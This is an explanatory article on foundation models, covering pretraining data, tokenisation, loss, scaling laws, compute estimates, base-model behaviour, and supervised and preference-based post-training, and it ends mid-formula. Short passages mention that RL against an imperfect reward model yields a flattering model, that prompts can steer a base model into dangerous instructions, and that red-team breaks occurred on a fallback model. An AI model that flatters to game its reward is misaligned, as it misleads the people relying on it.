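# Foundation models: general pretraining, later customisation, and what the layering means for safety

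## What a foundation model is

A foundation model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that a developer trains on a very broad collection of data and that the developer or others can then adapt to many tasks. The best-known families work mainly with language: OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Other foundation models generate images or video, control robots or predict protein structures. A single foundation model can underlie thousands of products, and many of the companies selling those products had no part in training it.

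Cost explains much of this arrangement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written for policymakers by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch takes hundreds of millions of dollars. The first stage of training alone uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Adapting an existing model can take as little as a page of instructions. So a few companies train the models that many others customise. This matters for safety because a flaw in the shared model can reach every product built on it, and the people who customise the model can add or remove protections.

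### Networks, weights and tokens

The model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function made up of simple units ("neurons") arranged in layers. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed rule, often replacing a negative total with zero. For example, if a neuron receives the numbers 0.5 and 2, and its weights are 0.8 and −0.1, the total is 0.4 − 0.2, or 0.2. If the second weight were 0.3 instead, the same inputs would give 1.0. The network's response to any input therefore depends on its weights. Foundation models typically have billions of parameters, according to *What are Foundation Models?*, a glossary entry from Stanford's AI institute, HAI. Nearly all of those parameters are weights.

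Training sets the weights. They start as random numbers, so the network's output is noise at first. The training software feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced the error, and adjusts all the weights a little accordingly. It repeats this an enormous number of times with new examples. Nobody writes in the rules of French grammar or a list of capital cities. Using the finished model, for example by having a conversation with it, normally doesn't change its weights.

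A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. "Appointment" might be one token, and an unusual surname might take four. The network uses the text so far to produce a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again until the answer is complete. The model's context is all the text it has to work with at that moment: the question, any accompanying instructions or documents, and the answer so far. The two ways to change what a given model does are to change its weights through training and to change its context by typing different text.

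Developers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints. Anthropic calls its own "snapshots" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. (A system card is the long safety document that a company publishes with a new model.) The US telecommunications agency NTIA also distinguishes the weights of a pretrained model from those of intermediate checkpoints and of models trained further. A reference to "the weights of Claude" is therefore incomplete without the checkpoint.

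### The Stanford definition

The term "foundation model" comes from Stanford University. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) applies it to any model "trained on broad data (generally using self-supervision at scale)" that people can adapt to a wide range of later tasks.

Broad data is data collected without a single task in mind. Anthropic trained the 5.1 models on public web material, on datasets both public and private, and on synthetic data, which other models had produced. There is no threshold at which data becomes broad, and it need not include language. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts models that predict protein structure as general-purpose AI because researchers can use them for other tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact or designing new peptides. Someone who takes breadth to mean the ability to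 talk about anything would not count these models.

In self-supervised training, the correct answers come from the data itself, so no human needs to label anything. Bommasani and colleagues give the example "I like ___ sprouts", where the network has to fill the gap with the word from the original sentence. GPT and its relatives predict the next token instead. The word "generally" in Bommasani and colleagues' definition means that foundation models are usually trained this way but don't have to be. They are defined mainly by their breadth and adaptability, and self-supervision is absent from both Stanford HAI's newer glossary entry and the legal definition in *California SB 53* (2025), a state law on large AI developers.

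In 2021, adapting a foundation model mostly meant fine-tuning it, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. But Bommasani and colleagues also described a newer method. GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters compared with 1.5 billion in its predecessor GPT-2, could take on a task from a plain description in its context, with no change to its weights. Nobody had specifically trained it to do this or expected that it would. Much of today's customisation relies on this ability.

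Developers used to train a separate model for each task. A clinic that wanted to sort incoming messages into bookings, cancellations and billing questions would have paid people to label a few thousand messages and trained a classifier on them. The classifier could do nothing else, so a reminder service or a translation tool required new data and a new model. Vision researchers were already reusing models before foundation models. For about a decade, they had pretrained networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then fine-tuned them for other tasks. But the cost of labelling limited how far this method could go, and self-supervision removed that limit. Bommasani and colleagues date the change in language research to around 2019, when it became normal to start from BERT, a language model from Google.

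Bommasani and colleagues found "language model" too narrow, and thought "general-purpose model" didn't convey that the model is unfinished and needs adapting before use. "Foundation" describes a role, so one model can be both an adaptation of another and a foundation for others. For example, OpenAI trained its coding model Codex starting from GPT-3, and GitHub then built its programming assistant Copilot on Codex. Bommasani and colleagues count Codex as a foundation model too.

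### Four things that people call "the model"

Because of that flexibility, "the model" can refer to at least four different objects, and a claim that is true of one may be false of another.

The base model is the checkpoint at the end of pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. It continues whatever text it is given. After "What time does the clinic open?", it may well produce three more questions, as though continuing a list on a website, because nobody has yet trained it to act as an assistant.

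The underlying model is the finished model that a product runs on. The model's developer produces it through post-training, which is further training that turns the base model into an assistant or an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools). When a company advertises that its service runs on Gemini, it means a model of this kind.

A customised version is a model whose behaviour someone has changed to suit a business, a task or a person. Fine-tuning may give it its own weights. It may also be the original model with a page of instructions added, though "version" is then a loose term because the weights are the same.

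The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a product such as ChatGPT, which it calls a system. ChatGPT combines several models with a chat window, web access, content processing and links to other applications. The extra parts affect safety as well as convenience. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the company adds safety instructions to the context, than in tests without them.

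People often call GPT, Gemini and Claude "base models" because so much else is built on them. Strictly, a base model is the output of pretraining, and the public rarely uses the base models of these families, because the versions released to customers have already been post-trained. Even careful writing can use the term loosely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* introduces "base model" in the strict sense but later describes a model release as giving others access to "the base model", although developers mostly release post-trained models. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, an earlier pair of Claude models, have the same finished weights. The Decoder's news report *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* says only that they "share the same base model". That is true but much too weak, because two models can start from one base checkpoint and differ in nearly every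 weight by the end of post-training.

### The layers in order

Four layers of work lie between raw data and the answer on a user's screen.

| Layer | Who acts | What they do | Do the weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The model's developer | Train a new network on broad data; the result is the base model | Yes, from random numbers |
| Post-training | Usually the same developer | Train the base model to act as an assistant or agent | Yes |
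| Customisation by a downstream developer | A business or person building on someone else's model | Write instructions, connect documents and tools, sometimes fine-tune | Only with fine-tuning |
| Customisation for one user | The user, or the product's software | Put preferences, stored notes and past conversations into the context | Normally not |

In practice, the stages are less orderly. Different organisations sometimes carry out different stages, and developers keep updating models after release. If a model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its weights, a downstream developer can redo the post-training. The developer can fine-tune a closed model only if the owner offers that as a service.

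A clinic's appointment assistant, for example, can be built on a foundation model. During pretraining, the model learned from billions of sentences what a dermatologist is, how people write dates, and that "my usual doctor" refers to a particular person. It learned nothing about this clinic. In post-training, the developer taught the model to treat a message as a request and answer it, to ask for missing details, and to call an outside program, such as a calendar, when needed.

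A small software firm then rents access to the finished model. The firm writes two pages of instructions with the clinic's opening hours, the doctors' names, a rule against giving medical advice and the number to pass on in an emergency, and it connects the clinic's calendar. At this point, the model has the same weights that every other customer uses. If the firm also fine-tunes the model on 2,000 old booking conversations to match the clinic's brisk tone, the fine-tuning produces a new checkpoint with different weights.

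A patient writes, "Can I move Thursday to next week?" The firm's software looks up its stored notes on her, which record that she prefers mornings and needs a room with step-free access. It puts those notes into the context along with the instructions, the open slots and her message. The assistant offers Tuesday at 9.30 on the ground floor. The assistant may seem to have got to know the patient because the software supplied these notes from an ordinary database. If the firm deletes them, the next conversation will start without any stored information about her.

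The layers also help locate faults. If the assistant offers a Sunday appointment at a clinic that closes on Sundays, the fault probably lies in the instructions or the calendar. If it handles English well but misreads messages in Somali, the likelier cause is too little Somali in the pretraining data, which the clinic can do little about. Many real failures are harder to locate because a weakness in the weights may appear only under one firm's instructions.

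### One model or two?

Two Anthropic releases do not fit these distinctions neatly. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as "the same underlying model". Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards, meaning measures to stop harmful output, in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations have to apply for Mythos through verification programmes. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the only difference is Mythos's more permissive safeguards. Anthropic described the preceding pair, 5.1, more exactly, as two configurations with identical weights.

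Judged by their weights, the two are one model, so any caution that post-training put into the weights is present in both. Anthropic blurs this point in the 5.1 system card by describing Mythos as having "more permissive safeguards" on one page and "no safeguards" on another. The second phrase cannot mean that Mythos does whatever anyone asks, because the same document records it refusing malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models. The differences are outside the weights, mainly in classifiers, which are separate programs that screen traffic and intervene when a request looks dangerous.

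Judged by what a customer gets, Fable and Mythos are two models. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the developer and blogger paddo (2026) cites a footnote in Anthropic's own results for version 5.1. According to the footnote, Fable scored 5.1 points below Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, because cybersecurity safeguards had interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Safeguards can do more than refuse a task. In July, a classifier had been passing Fable 5's hardest tasks to a different Claude model, Opus 4.8, so customers who selected Fable were sometimes reading the output of other weights. The substitution also matters for safety, because paddo reports that every successful break in Anthropic's attack tests of version 5.1 happened on the fallback model.

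Fable and Mythos are two products built on the same underlying model, but Fable can also bring in a second model without the customer choosing it. Whether to count models or products depends on the question being asked. Anthropic tests Mythos to learn what the weights are capable of, and Fable to learn what the general public will experience. An evaluator who tested only Fable could mistake the effect of a filter for a limit of the model, while one who tested only Mythos would never see the fallback to the second model.

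## How pretraining produces a general-purpose model

Pretraining works in much the same way for every large language model. The network starts with random weights. Developers prepare the text and split it into trillions of tokens, the network predicts each token in turn, and the training software measures the error and adjusts the weights. By the end, the network can translate, write code and do arithmetic, although its only task was to predict the next token.

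### Preparing the text

Most of the text comes from the web, and much of the web is poor training material. OpenAI's researchers considered training GPT-2 on Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages, but too many of its pages were unintelligible. They instead collected pages linked from the discussion site Reddit, keeping only links that other users had given at least three points. After cleaning, this left about 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text (Radford, Wu and colleagues, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, 2019).

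GPT-3 needed far more text, so OpenAI went back to Common Crawl and cleaned it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) describes three steps: keeping pages that resembled text OpenAI already trusted, removing near-duplicates, and mixing in books, Wikipedia and a larger version of the Reddit collection. The filtering cut 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, roughly 400 billion tokens. OpenAI also gave the better sources extra weight. Wikipedia supplied 3 billion of about 500 billion available tokens, but training ran through it 3.4 times, while covering less than half of the Common Crawl text.

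The researchers also tried to remove the questions and answers of the tests they planned to use from the training data, since a model can score well on a test it has memorised. A bug left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much, so they could only estimate the effect afterwards. They withheld or marked the results that looked inflated.

Newer pipelines also filter for other things. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes removing mass-produced and templated pages, because training on too much machine-written text can make a model worse. The company also sought out long documents such as scientific papers. Developers can also filter out dangerous material at this stage.

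Software then cuts the text into tokens. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts from the 256 possible values of a byte, the small unit in which computers store text. It repeatedly merges whichever neighbouring pieces occur together most often, so "t" and "h" become "th", and later "the". Common words end up as single tokens and rare ones stay in several pieces, but the method can represent any text. Radford and colleagues found that it used up vocabulary on separate entries for "dog" with a full stop, an exclamation mark and a question mark, so they blocked merges between letters and punctuation. GPT-2's vocabulary had 50,257 tokens, and DeepSeek-V4's has about 128,000.

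### Predicting a token and measuring the error

At every position in a document, the network assigns a probability to each token in the vocabulary, using only the tokens that come before. The training software then looks up the probability, p, of the token that really came next. The error, which researchers call the cross-entropy loss, is

loss = −log₂ p

A token that the network gave a probability of 1 costs nothing. A probability of 0.5 costs 1 bit, 0.25 costs 2 bits, and one in a thousand costs about 10. Here is the calculation for the sentence "The clinic closes on Sundays", with invented probabilities:

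| Next token | Probability the network gave it | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| The | 1/8 | 3 |
| clinic | 1/1,024 | 10 |
| closes | 1/32 | 5 |
| on | 1/4 | 2 |
| Sundays | 1/4 | 2 |

The sentence costs 22 bits, an average of 4.4 per token. Multiplying the five probabilities gives the probability of the whole sentence, about one in 4 million, and adding up the bits is the same calculation in logarithms. For a text of n tokens, the average loss is

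L = −(1/n) × Σ log₂ p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens)

An untrained network that spread its probability evenly over GPT-2's vocabulary would have a loss of 15.6 bits on every token. Training reduces this loss but can't eliminate it. The loss on "clinic" is high because almost any noun can follow "The" at the start of a text, and no amount of training will change this. But if an earlier sentence had mentioned weekend hours, a better network might have given "Sundays" a probability of one half, which would have reduced the loss on that token to 1 bit.

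Research papers usually use natural logarithms instead and give the loss in nats. One nat is 1.44 bits, so the loss on the example sentence averages about 3.05 nats per token.

### Adjusting the weights

The software works backwards from the loss through the layers to find the adjustment for each weight. It averages the adjustments over a large batch of text before each update, because those from any single sentence are unreliable. The batch for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger of the two V4 models, grew to 94.4 million tokens. At that size, one pass through its 33 trillion tokens of training data would take about 350,000 updates.

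The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each update. DeepSeek raised it gradually at the start, held it steady for most of the run and then cut it to a tenth of that value. Large steps help early on, when the weights are far from good values, but late in training they would undo fine adjustments. The company also started training on passages of about 4,000 tokens and gradually increased the length to a million.

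### Why one narrow task teaches so much

To predict varied text well, a model needs grammar, facts and skills such as arithmetic, as well as knowledge of which words tend to go together. After "The doctors who run the clinic", grammar makes "are" much more likely than "is". After "The capital of Mongolia is", the next word depends on a fact. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a page that asks for 347 × 28 and then begins a worked solution. Few web pages contain that exact sum, so the reliable way to give the right digits a high probability is to do the multiplication. Changes that make the network better at multiplying lower its loss on such pages, so training keeps them.

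Predicting text well also depends on modelling people. Marks and colleagues gave the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. The model continued the story with David writing a lukewarm reference that spoiled her chances. To make that continuation likely, a network has to keep track of what each character wants and knows. Training on forum threads, interviews and speeches likewise rewards a network for representing the speaker and their opinions, habits and gaps in knowledge.

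Radford and colleagues had made a more formal version of the argument in 2019. A conventional translation dataset pairs English sentences with French ones. If each pair is written as a line of text with an instruction at the front, learning to translate becomes next-token prediction scored only on the French part. A network that predicted all text perfectly would therefore also translate perfectly. No real network comes close, so the argument shows only that training a network to predict text also pushes it towards translating well. Experiments are needed to find out how well one learns to translate in practice.

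Web text also contains many accidental examples of tasks such as translation. In GPT-2's training data, Radford and colleagues found a speaker who disliked the word "perfume" and preferred the French "parfum", and a news item that quoted a politician in French and then gave the English. They had tried to keep only English text, but about 10 megabytes of French remained, which according to Brown and colleagues was enough for GPT-2 to show some ability to translate.

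However, the loss does not reward all knowledge equally, because grammar helps the model predict text on every page while an obscure date helps on only a handful. DeepSeek's tests of its two V4 base models fit this pattern. V4-Pro is more than five times the size of V4-Flash, but DeepSeek trained them on nearly the same amount of text, 33 trillion tokens for Pro and 32 trillion for Flash. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Pro scored 92.6 and Flash 90.8. On SimpleQA Verified, which asks short factual questions, Pro scored 55.2 and Flash 30.1. The most likely explanation is that the larger network had room for many more rare facts.

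The loss also does not reward truth as such. If most people who write about a subject share a misconception, a good predictor will reproduce it. If a document is a pupil's worksheet full of mistakes, the best prediction for the next line may be another mistake. OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B*, the release notice for a base model from a European research consortium, warns that "fluency should not be mistaken for accuracy".

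### From GPT-1 to GPT-3

OpenAI's first three GPT models used almost the same method at increasing scale, and each relied less on fine-tuning than the one before. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues introduced GPT-1 in June 2018 in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. They trained it on about 7,000 unpublished books, which they chose for their long stretches of continuous prose. They then fine-tuned it separately for each task and beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12. Pretraining gave the model a better starting point, but every new task still needed labelled examples.

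OpenAI tested GPT-2 in 2019 without fine-tuning it. On a test of questions about a given passage, it matched or beat three of four earlier systems that had been trained on more than 127,000 examples. It did poorly on general knowledge, answering only 4% of a set of real search-engine questions correctly.

Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens and tested it with three kinds of prompt: an instruction alone (zero-shot), an instruction with one worked example (one-shot), or as many examples as its context could hold, usually 10 to 100 (few-shot). For translation, a few-shot prompt might list English sentences with their French versions and end with an English sentence for the model to translate. They called this approach, in which the prompt specifies the task and the model's weights stay fixed, in-context learning.

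LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage, shows the effect of the examples. GPT-3 scored 76.2% without any. Part of the difficulty was that nothing in the passage indicated that the answer should be one word, so the model also gave probability to sensible longer continuations. When Brown and colleagues put several fill-in-the-blank examples before the passage, the score rose to 86.4%. With only one example it was 72.5%, lower than with none, perhaps because one example isn't enough to establish a pattern.

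Examples also helped on TriviaQA, a trivia quiz. GPT-3 scored 64.3% with an instruction alone and 68.0% with one example. With many examples it scored 71.2%, beating the best fine-tuned system of the time. Larger models generally gained more from examples than small ones. But on questions taken from search-engine queries, GPT-3 reached only 29.9%, against 44.5% for a fine-tuned system that could look up documents. It also did badly at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

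Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the examples it is given or recognises the task from pretraining. It surely recognises French translation. But GPT-3 could also use a made-up word in a sentence after a single definition, and for that it has to get some information from the context. Either way, people could now set a model a new task by typing a few examples.

### Scaling laws

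OpenAI had a reason to expect that a model a hundred times larger than GPT-2 would be worth the money. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) had trained networks of many sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters, and found that the loss fell along a smooth curve. When data was plentiful, the loss was proportional to N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters. Doubling the parameters therefore reduced the loss by only about 5%, since 2^−0.076 is about 0.95. Halving the loss would take about 10,000 times as many parameters (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026). But the curve held over many orders of magnitude, so a developer could fit it to cheap small models and forecast the loss of an expensive one before building it.

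Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any extra computing power should go into larger models, with only a little into more data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and disagreed. They described the loss by the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable (like "clinic" in the earlier example). The second term is the loss added by the network's finite size, and the third is the loss added by finite data. They found that the best way to use a larger computing budget was to increase parameters and training tokens in equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed the earlier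 Gopher, which used about the same computation but had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens.

The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published are now of historical interest. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, rebuilt 240 of the data points from the colours of dots in a chart and fitted the formula again:

| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
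| Published in 2022 | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| Refitted in 2024 | 1.82 | 482.0 | 0.35 | 2,085.4 | 0.37 |

The original fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the 2022 paper's lead authors confirmed, and rounding had made the published values worse. The 2022 constants imply an optimum of about 70 training tokens per parameter. The refitted ones imply about 20, which agrees with two other methods Hoffmann and colleagues used and with how they trained Chinchilla.

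With the refitted constants, the formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.97 nats, of which 0.08 comes from its limited size and another 0.08 from its limited data. It gives Gopher a loss of 2.00, with 0.05 from size and 0.13 from data, so its developers would have done better to train a smaller model on more text. Chinchilla's loss is only 0.03 lower, but it scored 67.5% on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, more than 7 percentage points above Gopher. Most of the loss is unpredictability that no model can remove, so small differences in the remainder can reflect large differences in ability. The formula predicts only the average loss, not which abilities will improve.

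Researchers have since revised nearly every part of this picture:

- **The formula.** Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found that it often fits worse than other methods and has little theoretical support. *Skaling* (2026) combined it with the earlier way in which Kaplan and colleagues had linked parameters and data, and predicted larger runs more accurately in most tests.
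- **The constants.** They depend on the data and on the choice of runs. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), two sets of runs on the same Wikipedia text gave values for A of 239 and 4.26 million.
- **Repeated text.** The 2022 law assumes that training uses every token once. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), later versions replace D with a smaller "effective" amount, because a second reading of the same page teaches the network less than the first.
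- **The goal.** Twenty tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but a developer also has to pay for running the model afterwards. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, developers deliberately train small models for far longer than this because small models are cheaper to run. Prelude 9B, with 9 billion parameters and about 10 trillion tokens, had roughly 1,100 tokens per parameter.

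The 2020 and 2022 results seem to have differed for mundane technical reasons. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the gap to a learning-rate schedule that did not match the length of each run. Barkeshli and colleagues could reproduce it by changing whether they counted the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers. Both factors may have contributed.

It is not settled why the loss follows a power law. A popular idea is that the pattern comes from language, where word frequencies also follow a power law. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) support a version of this in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They predicted how fast the loss falls as training data increases, using two statistics of the text: how quickly the correlation between tokens fades with distance, and how much a longer context narrows down the next token. The prediction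 matched their experiments, although these used small models. But when Barkeshli and colleagues trained networks on random walks through a random graph, which contain no power laws, the loss still followed one. So the statistics of language may determine how steeply the loss falls without being the reason it follows a power law.

### Two recent recipes

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, but it uses only 49 billion of them on any one token. Most layers of an ordinary network apply all their weights to every token, but each layer of V4-Pro contains 384 small subnetworks, or "experts", and a router picks six of them for each token. One more expert handles every token. The model can therefore store as much as a very large network while using only as much computation as a much smaller one. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, 110 times as many as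 GPT-3. The training data included mathematics, computer code, web pages and long documents, and towards the end DeepSeek added data on how agents work.

The design also made training less stable. The loss sometimes jumped, and DeepSeek traced the jumps to extreme values in the expert layers, which the router seemed to make worse. Going back to an earlier checkpoint helped only for a while. DeepSeek solved the problem by having the router use slightly out-of-date weights whenever a jump occurred and by capping extreme values. Its researchers say they do not fully understand why these measures work.

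The chipmaker Nvidia has published more about its data. Its report *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active per token. Nvidia pretrained the model on 15 trillion tokens chosen for diversity, then on 5 trillion chosen for quality. The share of web pages fell from about 49% in the first phase to about 38% in the second, while the share of carefully filtered PDF documents rose. The rest included code, mathematics, legal texts, material in 11 languages besides English and some assistant-style examples.

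Nvidia saved the best data for the second phase so that it would arrive while the weights were settling into their final values, as the learning rate fell to a hundredth of its peak. A small amount of late data can have a large effect. In one experiment, Nvidia took a smaller model already trained on 14.9 trillion tokens and trained it on another 100 billion, less than 1% of that amount, from a mixture that included new legal datasets. The model averaged 74.7 on LegalBench, a set of legal tasks, against 64.6 without those datasets.

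Even choosing the final weights involved some judgement. Nvidia saved a checkpoint every 25 billion tokens, averaged the weights of neighbouring checkpoints in many combinations and tested the results. It picked an average of checkpoints spanning 500 billion tokens of training that balanced knowledge, mathematics and code, then trained this further on long documents to produce the base model.

### Estimating the computation

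A simple rule gives the approximate amount of arithmetic in a training run:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Kaplan and colleagues derived the 6 by counting the operations per weight for each token. To process a token, the network uses each weight for one multiplication and one addition, or 2 operations. Working backwards to find the adjustments takes about twice as many, which adds 4. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the rule gives 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations.

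| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (2026) | 55 billion | 20 trillion | 6.6 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

V4-Pro took about 31 times as much computation as GPT-3, although it uses fewer than a third as many parameters on each token. Using its full 1.6 trillion parameters in the rule would give 3.2 × 10²⁶, more than 30 times too high.

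The rule leaves out attention, the mechanism by which the network compares each token with earlier ones, which takes more computation as the text gets longer. Under Kaplan and colleagues' formula, attention would add about 5% to the total for a standard network of V4-Pro's width reading 4,000 tokens. At a million tokens, it would take nearly 12 times as much computation as everything else. DeepSeek designed a compressed form of attention to avoid most of that computation and trained the model on shorter texts first, so the true figure for V4-Pro is probably somewhat above the estimate but not many times larger.

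The rule also covers only one uninterrupted pretraining run. It excludes small trial models, the stretches that DeepSeek had to repeat after the loss jumped, the work of generating synthetic text, all post-training and all later use by customers. It also counts operations without regard to how long each one takes. Nvidia did much of Nemotron's training with 4-bit numbers, which modern chips process much faster than the 16-bit numbers common in earlier training.

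### How a base model behaves

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. *LLMs roleplay characters*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a moisturiser review that breaks off at "the difference is night and". A base model will supply "day" and then probably keep praising the moisturiser, because such reviews usually continue that way.

A base model continues a question as it would any other text, so it may follow it with more questions. The network assigns some probability to both an answer and a further question, and the software picks between them partly by chance, so the result can differ between attempts.

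*AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) used language models to extend existing texts in English and Czech. Base models, including the largest Llama 3.1, continued each text when given only its opening. The assistant versions needed an instruction to do so. Without one, they tended to analyse the passage, summarise it or answer questions about it.

A base model can write in as many voices as its training data contains. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) describes using this to imitate particular people. For a Reddit discussion, the researchers gave the model the title and the posts so far, each with its author's username, followed by the name of the next person to post. Without any instructions, the model wrote that person's post. When they gave it a conversation between a person and a chatbot and stopped just before the human's turn, it wrote the human's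 message. It could do this because next-token prediction does not tie a model to the assistant's side of a conversation.

A raw base model has no dependable safeguards because its response to a dangerous request depends on what sort of document the request resembles. It might continue with instructions, a stranger's angry reply or a refusal. Someone who wants the instructions can write an opening that makes them the likely continuation. OpenEuroLLM states that Prelude 9B has no refusal behaviour and should not be used as a chatbot without further training.

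*The Assistant Axis* (2026), however, found evidence that base models already contain helpful human characters, among many others. It identified the pattern of internal activity that goes with acting as an assistant in post-trained versions of Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1, then strengthened that pattern in the matching base models. When these models completed sentences such as "My job is to", their completions shifted towards helpful human roles. Some recent base models also follow instructions fairly well, probably because their pretraining included assistant-style text near the end. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) suspected this of the base model it used.

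With the right context, a base model can act as an assistant without any change to its weights. Marks and colleagues describe an early method in which researchers put 14 sample conversations, all with a helpful assistant, before the user's request. This makes a helpful reply the most likely continuation, so the base model writes one.

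## How post-training makes an assistant, and where pretraining ends

A prompt full of sample conversations can make a base model act as an assistant, but the samples take up context every time and the behaviour disappears without them. Post-training puts the behaviour into the weights. Developers combine imitation of example answers, learning from preferences, reinforcement learning on answers that software can check, and distillation from other models.

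### Imitating example answers

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects prompts with good responses and trains the model to predict the responses. For "What time does the clinic open?", the response might be "At 8.30 on weekdays. Would you like to book an appointment?" The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that only the m tokens of the response count:

L_SFT = −(1/m) × Σ log₂ p(response tokenᵢ | prompt, earlier response tokens)

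The network reads the prompt, but training scores only its predictions of the answer, so the weights move towards writing answers rather than more questions. In the long training conversations for *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, Nvidia scored only the last reply. It deliberately left some mediocre replies in the earlier turns so that the model would learn to recover from a weak start without learning to produce one.

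Humans can write the responses, but other AI models now write many of them. Nvidia took examples from models by DeepSeek, OpenAI and several Chinese companies. For software repair, it recorded agents working on real bug reports and threw out many of the recordings, such as those in which the agent never tested its changes or kept undoing its own edits. Some of those agents had fixed the bug, but SFT would also have taught the model their bad habits.

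Safety training can also start at this stage. Nvidia used about 45,000 English examples in which the response follows a policy chosen for that kind of prompt. It translated them into six languages, translated the results back to check them, and discarded the 10–15% of translations whose meaning had changed too much.

SFT uses far less data than pretraining. Nvidia's two SFT stages used about 70 billion tokens, 0.35% of the 20 trillion used in pretraining. In *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects*, Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni (2026) found that SFT works best with a small set of examples that are hard for the pretrained model, and that a large set can dilute what the model learned in pretraining. Their proofs concern a very simple network that learns linear regression, but experiments with GPT-2's architecture on the same task gave consistent results.

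### Learning from preferences

It is often easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model gives each answer a score, r, and the usual formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

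P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. Once the predictions are good enough, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This last step is reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns from scores on its own output rather than from examples to copy.

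AI models can also supply the comparisons. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* traces this change through two papers from 2022. The first used human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, and largely left out honesty because its authors thought other techniques might teach it better. The second introduced Constitutional AI, in which the model criticises and revises its own answers using a written list of principles. An AI model then uses the same principles to choose between answers.

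A reward model is only an approximation of what people want. If it slightly overrates long or flattering answers, enough RL will produce a long-winded flatterer. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

J = average reward − β × D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π stands for the probabilities that the model in training gives to possible answers, and π_ref for those of the starting model. The KL divergence, D_KL, is the average of ln(π/π_ref) over the answers the model in training writes. An answer that has become ten times as likely counts as ln 10, or about 2.3, in that average. The developer chooses β, which sets how strongly training penalises divergence from the starting model.

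The formula has an exact best solution, in which each answer's probability is proportional to

π_ref × e^(r/β)

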